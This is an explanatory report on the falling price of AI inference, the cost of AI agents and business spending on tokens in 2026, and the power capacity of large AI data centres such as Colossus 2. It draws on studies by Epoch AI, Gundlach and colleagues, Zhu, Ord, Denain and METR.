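The cost of a given level of performance also tends to fall fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75× a year at first, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest this is because a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers. A series that covers only the first few months will therefore show a very high rate. Newness doesn't fully explain the high rates, though, because Epoch AI found that the prices of older levels also fell faster after January 2024. When it excluded earlier prices, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× a year.

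### Prices since early 2025

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) extended the measurement to September 2026 with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13× a year. It fell faster on mathematics (16× to 19×) than on games (7× to 10×).

In one example from Roodman and Bye, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. They identify the earlier model as o3 but give the release date of the smaller o3-mini.

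The price of answers at GPT-4's own level has probably fallen more slowly. If the December 2024 price of $0.12 per million tokens fell 4.7× a year, it would reach about half a cent by December 2026. The cheapest of 318 models on sale in March 2026 cost one cent per million tokens. For most users, any further saving at this level is too small to notice.

Broader price indexes fall much more slowly than the price of the cheapest model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell about 40 percent a year (a factor of 1.7), but it did not fall in the last six months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a fall of about 70 percent a year (a factor of 3.3) on one large marketplace.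 Both indexes include many models that nobody would choose on price alone.

Both studies found that the saving comes almost entirely from new models. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, and in Zhu's data the prices of existing models fell only about 7 percent a year. A customer who stays with the same model gets very little of the 13× saving.

### The price of a whole benchmark

A price per token can mislead because some models use far more tokens than others to answer the same question. If the price per token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens, each answer costs 50 percent more. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study for this reason.

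In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost) = a + b × (transformed score) + c × time

where c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The transformation, ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)) for a score Y, allows for the fact that scores can't go above 100 percent. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

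The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and by a factor of 11.7 a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, the estimate is a factor of 4.7 a year, but it is based on 13 prices and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

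Gundlach and colleagues say these rates are lower than Epoch AI's earlier ones because they counted the extra tokens, left out the market's first years, and included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch AI, they found that prices fell faster for higher levels of performance, by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model of the day on these tests rose 3× to 18× per year. Part of the progress in scores came from this extra spending. At a fixed cost, GPQA scores improved about half as fast as they did when spending could rise.

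### Separating algorithms, chips and profit margins

Prices can fall because models need less computation, because chips do it more cheaply or because sellers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues first try to remove the effect of margins by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep prices close to running costs. The researchers treat the price trend of these models as the trend in cost, and any faster fall in the wider market as a sign of shrinking margins. They then divide the yearly fall in cost by the yearly fall in hardware costs and attribute the remainder to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

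| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The hardware figure seems to contain a small mistake. It is based on the cost of computation falling 30 percent a year, but the title of the Epoch AI study it comes from refers to a 30 percent gain in performance per dollar, which lowers the cost by only 23 percent. Correcting this raises the remainder to about 3.6×. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49× a year for AI chips gives 3.1×. Both results are well inside the confidence intervals, which run from about 1.5× to 7×.

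Which models are included matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by only 1.2× a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware alone. They think this is because many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. The 3× figure is therefore the progress available to a buyer who always picks the best-value model.

An earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared the prices of old and new open-weight models at a single time in 2025, when providers were running all of them on current chips, so it didn't need to divide out hardware improvements. Different methods gave price falls of 3× to 12× a year. This supports a figure of at least 3×, though the comparison may overstate the prices of old models, because the cheapest providers tend to stop offering them.

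### Subsidies and models tuned to tests

AI companies have lost a lot of money, so some prices may be below cost. A steady subsidy would not affect these rates, because it lowers the first and last prices by the same proportion, but a growing one would inflate them. If the companies selling open-weight models charged their full cost in April 2024 and only half of it by November 2025, the measured fall would be 1.55 times too large each year, and the 3.2× for algorithms would really be about 2.1×. Nobody outside these companies has the accounts to rule this out.

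Profit margins changed at times. Prices dropped suddenly around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Price falls that come from shrinking margins stop once prices reach cost, while better methods can keep lowering the cost.

A second problem is that developers may train models on test questions or very similar material. A small model can then match an older, larger model's score without being as useful. Zhu checked for this by looking for benchmarks on which newer models did unexpectedly well, and found the pattern in six of the nine benchmarks the test could cover. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated fall in price by at least half under two of Zhu's three methods. Under the third, the change was small and could have been due to chance.

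This is the most serious reason to doubt the very high rates, because they depend on small models that barely reach a threshold. It doesn't undermine the basic finding, because by December 2024 Phi 4 scored 20 points above GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, and several other cheap models beat GPT-4 on other tests.

### Fewer parameters for each token

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide the technical savings into two groups. Some reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token, and others make each parameter cheaper to run.

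The simplest way to use fewer parameters is to build a smaller model. At two operations per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, while one with 8 billion needs 16 billion. Prices are also roughly proportional to size. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 cost $3.50 per million tokens with 405 billion parameters, $0.72 with 70 billion and $0.10 with 8 billion, or roughly one cent per billion parameters.

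Developers improve small models by distilling larger ones into them and by training them on far more text than they would need for the cheapest training run that reaches the same quality. This raises the one-time cost of training but lowers the cost of every answer.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. It cost $0.48 per million tokens at release, a seventh of the price of the largest Llama 3.1 model, and scored higher than that model on GPQA Diamond.

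The saving in memory is smaller. The chips must hold all 671 billion parameters, and different tokens need different experts. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses 4 of them at random. Processing one token requires reading 6 percent of the experts from memory, but processing 32 tokens from different users together requires reading about 87 percent. The design therefore works best for large providers, who can spread each reading over many users. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at higher scores and ordinary models did at the lowest scores, though the mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer.

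### Cheaper running for each parameter

To see how the other savings work, suppose a provider rents one Nvidia H100 for $3 an hour and wants to run a model with 70 billion parameters on it. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 3.4 terabytes per second.

At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes and doesn't fit. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, a technique called quantization, shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes and makes each reading of the parameters four times as fast. Rounding also loses some accuracy, and developers try to limit the loss by rounding the most sensitive parts less.

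The remaining 45 gigabytes can hold the KV cache, the stored results for earlier tokens. Suppose the model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head stores two lists of 128 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 megabytes

and a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 21 gigabytes, so only two conversations fit. If every eight heads share the same stored lists, a design known as grouped-query attention, each conversation takes 2.6 gigabytes and 17 fit. Some newer models compress the cache further.

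A chip that can hold more conversations can run larger batches, so each reading of the parameters serves more users. Because decoding is memory-bound, a single user gets at most about 90 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost the provider about $9. With 17 users, each gets about 43 tokens per second, but the chip produces 730 in total and a million tokens cost about $1.15. Real chips fall short of these limits, but the eightfold difference in cost shows why providers want full batches.

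Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. The large model keeps the draft up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own, so each pass yields on average

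1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens

If each drafted token takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, the step takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary one, and output is 2.4 times as fast. With the right checking rule, answer quality does not change. The gain shrinks when batches are so large that the chip has no spare computing capacity.

### Where algorithms end and chips begin

Speculative decoding makes answers cheaper but increases the number of operations, because the large model checks drafts that it rejects. Quantization also makes answers cheaper without reducing the number of operations. Both count as algorithmic progress in a study based on prices, but not in one based on FLOP.

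Some of the techniques also depend on the chip. Smaller models and shared attention lists save money on any hardware. Four-bit parameters save memory on any chip, but they speed up arithmetic only on chips with four-bit circuits, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Very large mixture-of-experts models need fast links between chips, and large batches need a lot of memory.

Analysts therefore have to decide how to divide the savings between hardware and algorithms. On Qwen3.5, performance per dollar rose 2.3× a year from the H100 to the B300, partly because of 4-bit arithmetic and better software. The cost of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6× a year. If the whole 2.3× counts as hardware progress, algorithms account for 2×. If hardware accounts for only 1.4×, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, algorithms account for 3.2×.

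*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes about 104 percent of the fall in inference costs to software and design, and minus 1 percent to graphics chips, which would mean that chips made inference slightly more expensive. But the software share is a remainder, so it includes any hardware gain that the chip term misses, such as a newer chip doing more work per hour. The split by Gundlach and colleagues, which gives hardware 15 to 21 percent of the fall on a logarithmic scale, is more believable.

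### Flagship prices and cheaper tiers

Du's more useful result concerns the difference between expensive and cheap models. From 60 list prices between 2020 and early 2026, Du estimated how long the price per input token took to halve in each of three tiers:

| Tier, by input price per million tokens | Prices in sample | Time to halve | Yearly fall | Variation explained by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
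| Economy, under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 1.9× | 19% |
| Middle, $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 1.6× | 31% |
| Flagship, over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 1.2× | 3% |

All three rates are far below 13× a year because Du does not hold quality fixed. An economy model from 2026 is both cheaper and much better than one from 2023.

The flagship figure hardly counts as a trend, since the date explains only 3 percent of the variation in price. The tier limits also create part of the result, because any flagship that drops below $5 leaves its tier, so the average there can't fall very far. Du also applies the limits inconsistently, using GPT-4, at $30, both as an example of a flagship and as the start of the middle tier's decline.

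Still, other evidence suggests that flagship prices don't fall steadily. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, 2.5 times GPT-4's original price. Its first reasoning model, o1, cost $15, while DeepSeek's rival model, R1, cost $0.55 when it came out in early 2025. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power, not the cost of reasoning. Market power probably explains much of the gap, though the models differed and R1 may have been cheaper to run.

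By September 2026, mid-tier models offered 90 percent of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost, according to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026). A seller can keep charging flagship prices only while its model stays ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of marketplace revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, though its list price usually stayed the same. Most of the decline came from customers moving to newer models from rival companies.

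## AI agents in 2026: cheaper tokens, larger bills

Customers can pay more for AI even as tokens get cheaper, because their bill has three parts:

total bill = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

A customer who has the same work done every year pays less and less by switching to cheaper models. But in 2026 many customers moved from asking questions to using agents. An agent is a model that works in steps, using a tool such as a file editor or a web browser, reading the result and deciding what to do next. One agent task can take a thousand times as many tokens as one answer.

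### From one answer to forty steps

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists the model's prices per million tokens as $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input (text the system has already processed) and $30 for output. Suppose a programmer pastes in 2,000 tokens of code and gets a 500-token answer. Then suppose an agent does the whole repair in 40 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and receives 1,000 tokens of results. It also has to resend everything so far to the model at every step, most of which is cached.

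| | Single answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 2,262,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 40,000 |
| Cost | $0.025 | $2.82 |

The agent costs 113 times as much as a single answer. Even if the price of a given capability keeps falling 13× a year, it would take almost two years for the agent's task to cost what the single answer costs today. The agent may still be the better purchase because it finishes the job.

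The average price per token is lower for the agent, at $1.18 per million compared with $10 for the single answer, because most of the agent's tokens are cached input. A company that switched from single answers to agents would see its average price fall by 88 percent and its bill rise, even if the price list stayed the same.

### Price changes in 2026

In the summer, prices fell for all but the best AI models. In March, many people in the industry had expected AI to get more expensive, and events in the spring seemed to support them. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, had told reporters that the model developers would have to raise prices once they went public, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*.

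| 2026 | Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | double GPT-5.4's price |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | down 20% |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | down 80% |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | planned rise to $3 / $15 cancelled |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | cached input down 75% |

OpenAI said GPT-5.5's shorter answers would partly offset its higher price. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* cites usage logs from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, which partly support this. Answers were 19 to 34 percent shorter for inputs over 10,000 tokens, but 52 percent longer for inputs of 2,000 to 10,000. The average price per million tokens rose by 49 to 92 percent, depending on input length. Artificial Analysis found that the cost of running its benchmarks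 rose by only 20 percent. Real requests are better evidence of what customers paid, though OpenRouter's averages are per token, not per finished task.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the summer cuts three weeks after the models launched. OpenAI kept the input price of its best model, Sol, at $5, so the gap between its cheapest and most expensive models widened from 5-fold to 25-fold. The company credits greater efficiency. Under human direction, Sol rewrote some of the software that runs on the chips, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and ran experiments that made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. Together these gains would lower costs by about 30 percent, well short of the 80 percent cut in the cheapest model's input price. OpenAI lists other improvements without giving their size, but competition probably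 mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic introduced Sonnet 5 at temporary prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, then made those prices permanent three weeks before they were due to rise. Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Willison notes that it produces about 30 percent more tokens from the same text than the tokenizer of the previous model, Sonnet 4.6. A million input tokens cost $3 with Sonnet 4.6. The same text costs about $2.60 with Sonnet 5, 13 percent less, and would have cost about $3.90 after the planned increase.

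Some of the other cuts were temporary or narrow. Google halved the input price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to $0.75 and launched its successor at the same price, but both are due to rise to $1.50 on 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Fable 5.1 has the same base price as its predecessor, and only cached input got cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Cheaper cached input helps agents more than other uses. In the 40-step example, a 75 percent cut in its price would reduce the bill by 30 percent.

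### List prices and what businesses paid

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, can see what its American customers pay for tokens. Their average price per million tokens fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. To keep revenue from these customers steady, model companies would have had to sell them 69 percent more tokens.

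Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, sees two causes: lower list prices and customers moving to simpler models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Fortune). Some businesses now make a mid-tier model such as Terra or Sonnet the default for all staff. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent a month later, but was still higher than at the start of July.

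Neither cause fully explains the fall in prices in August. Between 1 August and early September, the average price fell 38 percent at OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22 percent at Anthropic, to $0.90. But OpenAI had already cut its list prices on 30 July, and Anthropic cancelled its higher price before any customer paid it. Unless Ramp's index lags by some weeks, most of the fall must have come from changes in what customers bought. The move away from frontier models was too small to explain that much of the fall. Even if all other models were free, a drop in the frontier share from 53 to 45 percent would lower the average price by only 15 percent.

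The rest probably came from customers switching between the cheaper models, and perhaps from longer agent sessions. Luna costs a tenth as much as Terra, so moving work from Terra to Luna cuts the price by 90 percent without changing the frontier share. The 80 percent price cut also gave customers a reason to switch to Luna, so the effects of the cut and the switching are hard to separate. If Ramp's figures include cached tokens, longer agent sessions would lower the average price too. On OpenRouter, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $9.37 per million tokens for the shortest inputs and $1.31 for the longest.

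### What heavy users spend

Most companies spend very little on AI. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median Ramp customer paid $11.38 per employee per month, and the top 10 percent paid $611. The top 1 percent paid $7,205 in August. Roytburg reports that this small group provides about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) found a similar gap. More than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in all of 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. A few firms planned to spend so much that they raised the average to $3,108, above the cutoff for the top tenth.

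In the spring, some technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive said an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May. In August, spending per employee at the top 1 percent of companies in Ramp's data fell by 9.7 percent from $7,976. This is weak evidence of a lasting decline, because many engineers take holidays in August and late transactions may raise the figure, as they raised July's by about 8 percent.

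OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year, more than twice the Nvidia chief's target. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so it spends less than that. But when chips are scarce, the list price is a fair guide to what this use costs the company, because it could use the same chips to serve paying customers.

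### Does a new capability stay expensive?

A developer pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its customers. But reasoning models and agents get better results partly by using more tokens, which add to the cost of every task. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this recurring cost makes recent progress in AI less affordable than it looks.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the ordinary model it was probably built from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only 6 points higher when both models used the same number of tokens. The other 28 points came from letting the reasoning model write up to 30 times as much. Across three tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63 to 92 percent of the gain. The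 comparison covers one pair of models from one company, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated what agents cost per hour of human work. He divided the budget an agent needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon, using figures from a METR chart on which a human software engineer costs $120 an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost much more. GPT-5 reached $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

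Ord warned that the costs for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, expensive model and could be several times too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes Ord's conclusion, and a more detailed analysis on the same blog traces the high figures to a more serious problem with the method. The budget in METR's chart is a limit on spending per task, and it has to be large enough for the longest tasks an agent can finish, because those successes raise its time horizon. Dividing this limit by the time horizon therefore treats a typical task as if it cost as much as a much longer one. GPT-5 needed a limit of over $10 to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, but the median cost of its successful attempts at tasks of that length was $1.29.

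Successful runs by frontier agents on tasks at the edge of their abilities cost about 3 percent as much as human labour, and that share had not risen as the tasks got longer. Time horizons grew almost as fast when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as human labour.

The 3 percent figure leaves out failed attempts and checking. Suppose an engineer would charge $240 for a two-hour task, and an agent succeeds on its second attempt, with each attempt costing $7.20. If the engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, the checking costs $60 and the tokens about $14. The agent is still much cheaper, but most of the bill is for human time, which doesn't get cheaper as token prices fall.

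### The first year and the years after

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that a new capability can be expensive when it first appears but argues that it doesn't stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, 88 percent fewer.

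The saving in money was smaller, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about 5× a year. Denain estimates that costs generally fall by very roughly 5× to 10× a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

These rates give an idea of how long a high starting price matters. If a capability first costs r times as much as human labour and its cost falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches the human price after

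ln(r) ÷ ln(g) years

Even at Ord's figure of $350 an hour, o3 started at 2.9 times the human price, so the wait would be six to eight months. It would lengthen if each new capability started at a higher multiple of human cost than the last. Ord feared this, but the costs of METR's successful runs show no sign of it.

Denain also doubts Ord's estimate that a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the training that produces reasoning models, to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Ord based this on an OpenAI chart on which scores rose half as steeply with training as with inference. The chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axes. The estimate is also very sensitive to the training slope. If better training methods doubled that slope, 100 times more training would be enough. Denain cites a much smaller-scale study in which a better method more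 than doubled the slope.

The weakest part of Denain's case is its reliance on benchmarks. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and, as Denain acknowledges, seem more likely to fail elsewhere. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a capable agent, which would eventually slow the fall in cost.

Newer data on cost per task only partly settle the question. OpenAI says Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6 percent of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall, but the company chose the comparison. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task at a given level of quality, and withdrew an earlier result on it. This doesn't contradict Denain, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had data on only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's estimate of a 13× yearly fall.

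So far, the evidence supports Denain's view for customers who can wait a year. Those who always want the newest capability benefit little from these savings, because each new flagship model launches at a top-tier price and can take on longer tasks.

### Agents against human researchers

In July, METR (2026) proposed a more direct comparison of agents and people. Agents usually make quick progress on a small budget and then stall, while people improve more steadily. The agent's expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which the two have made equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

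METR tried this on the contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Two leading contributors said a 1 percent improvement took them around 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest. Agents then spent over $10,000 per run trying to improve a record from March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300.

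Newer models may do better, and METR didn't test people and agents working together. Savings are also unusually hard to find in this contest, because people had already improved the program many times.

Cheaper tokens would have made little difference to these results. In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money paid for the chips that ran the agents' experiments, so halving the price of tokens would have cut the total by only 5 to 15 percent. METR thinks its setup wasted some of that chip time, but estimates that a more efficient one would not have changed the expenditure horizons much.

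## Colossus 2 and the growth of AI data centres

Heavier use of AI requires more chips, and the chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI and now part of SpaceX, and Anthropic also uses it. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips and an IT power of 1,246 megawatts, which is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

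### From a warehouse to a gigawatt

xAI bought a Memphis warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The first chips were running about seven months later. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), except those for November, which are from its newer estimate.

| Date | Nvidia Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | IT power, megawatts | Cost, $ billion |
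|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 | 9.1 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 | 18.6 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 35.8 |
| November 2026 | – | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | – |
| February 2027 (projected) | – | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | 58.0 |

Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of IT power within 21 months of the first land clearing. Sites of this size usually take about 25 months.

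xAI saved time by generating its own electricity. It bought a former power plant site just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed gas turbines there. Medium-voltage lines carry the power to the data centre, according to Cleanview. Epoch AI thinks xAI may have chosen Mississippi because it expected faster approval. Many of the turbines had no permit. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, cites emails from regulators for that number.

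The site also has large batteries. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reports a count of 720 battery containers in July satellite images. The batteries could let the site disconnect from the grid for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, needs to reduce demand.

Colossus 2 has since begun to draw more power from the grid, but the amount is uncertain. On 29 November, Musk said a new 500-kilovolt link to TVA was adding almost a gigawatt. TVA had given no figure, and its last documented approval was for over 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Two days later, The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the link was in use.

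### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Data-centre owners rarely publish how much power their sites use, but computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Removing that much heat takes rows of large fans outside the building, and satellites can photograph them.

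Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products:

IT power = number of units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same capacity. Air pollution permits also help, because companies usually need one for backup generators and gas turbines, and the applications often list every machine.

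The method fails if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

If the number of chips is public, a more reliable method is to multiply it by the server power per chip, then add 14 percent for other computing equipment. SpaceX gave the chip counts for Colossus 2 in the prospectus for its initial public offering. The servers for the first 110,000 chips drew about 210 megawatts, or 239 with the other equipment included. For June 2026 this method gives 946 megawatts, compared with estimates of about 850 based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the turbines.

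Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates, across all the sites it covers, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is too imprecise to rank sites of similar size. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts.

The estimates are precise enough to check some company claims. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The site probably reached a gigawatt between June and November. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Memphis site and one in the United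 Arab Emirates, and also found that company announcements did not match the activity visible in satellite images.

### Watts per H100

Dividing the IT power of Colossus 2 by its computing capacity gives

1,246 megawatts ÷ 1.475 million = 845 watts per H100-equivalent

An actual H100 needs much more, about 1,450 watts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and other computing equipment adds 14 percent. Colossus 2 therefore gets 1.7 times as much 8-bit computing from each watt as H100s would, the same improvement as from the H100 to the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. With H100s, the same capacity would need about 2.1 gigawatts.

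The older power figure of 946 megawatts, which is still quoted, corresponds to the June capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Together they give 851 watts per H100-equivalent, almost the same result. Dividing 946 megawatts by the newer capacity of 1.475 million would make the site look a third more efficient than it is.

| Site | Main user or owner | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
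|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 845 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,268 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 809 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 878 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 827 |

New Carlisle needs about 50 percent more power for the same computing, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips.

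xAI used the better efficiency to build a larger site. Its earlier Memphis data centre has 340 megawatts of IT power and a mixture of H100s, H200s and B200s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Colossus 2 has 5.3 times as much computing capacity and 3.7 times as much power.

### Why power demand still rises

The same thing is happening across the industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, while performance per watt grows about 1.4× a year. The power that newly sold chips need therefore grows by

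2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8× a year

and doubles about every 14 months. To keep it level, chips would have to become 2.5 times as efficient every year. Even then, total power would keep rising, because most new chips add to the old ones instead of replacing them.

The efficiency figure is for leading AI chips. Epoch AI found that efficiency improved by only 26 percent a year across a broader set of graphics processors. At that rate, the power needed for new chips would double every year.

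The largest individual sites show nearly the same gap between growth in computing capacity and growth in power. Epoch AI found that computing capacity at the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The ratio of these rates is 1.4×, which matches the usual annual gain in performance per watt. The close match is partly luck, since both trends are based on a handful of sites.

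Global AI power capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the rated power of all the AI chips sold by 2.5, to allow for servers, networks and cooling. The estimate assumes that all the chips run at once, so actual consumption is lower. Large sites typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

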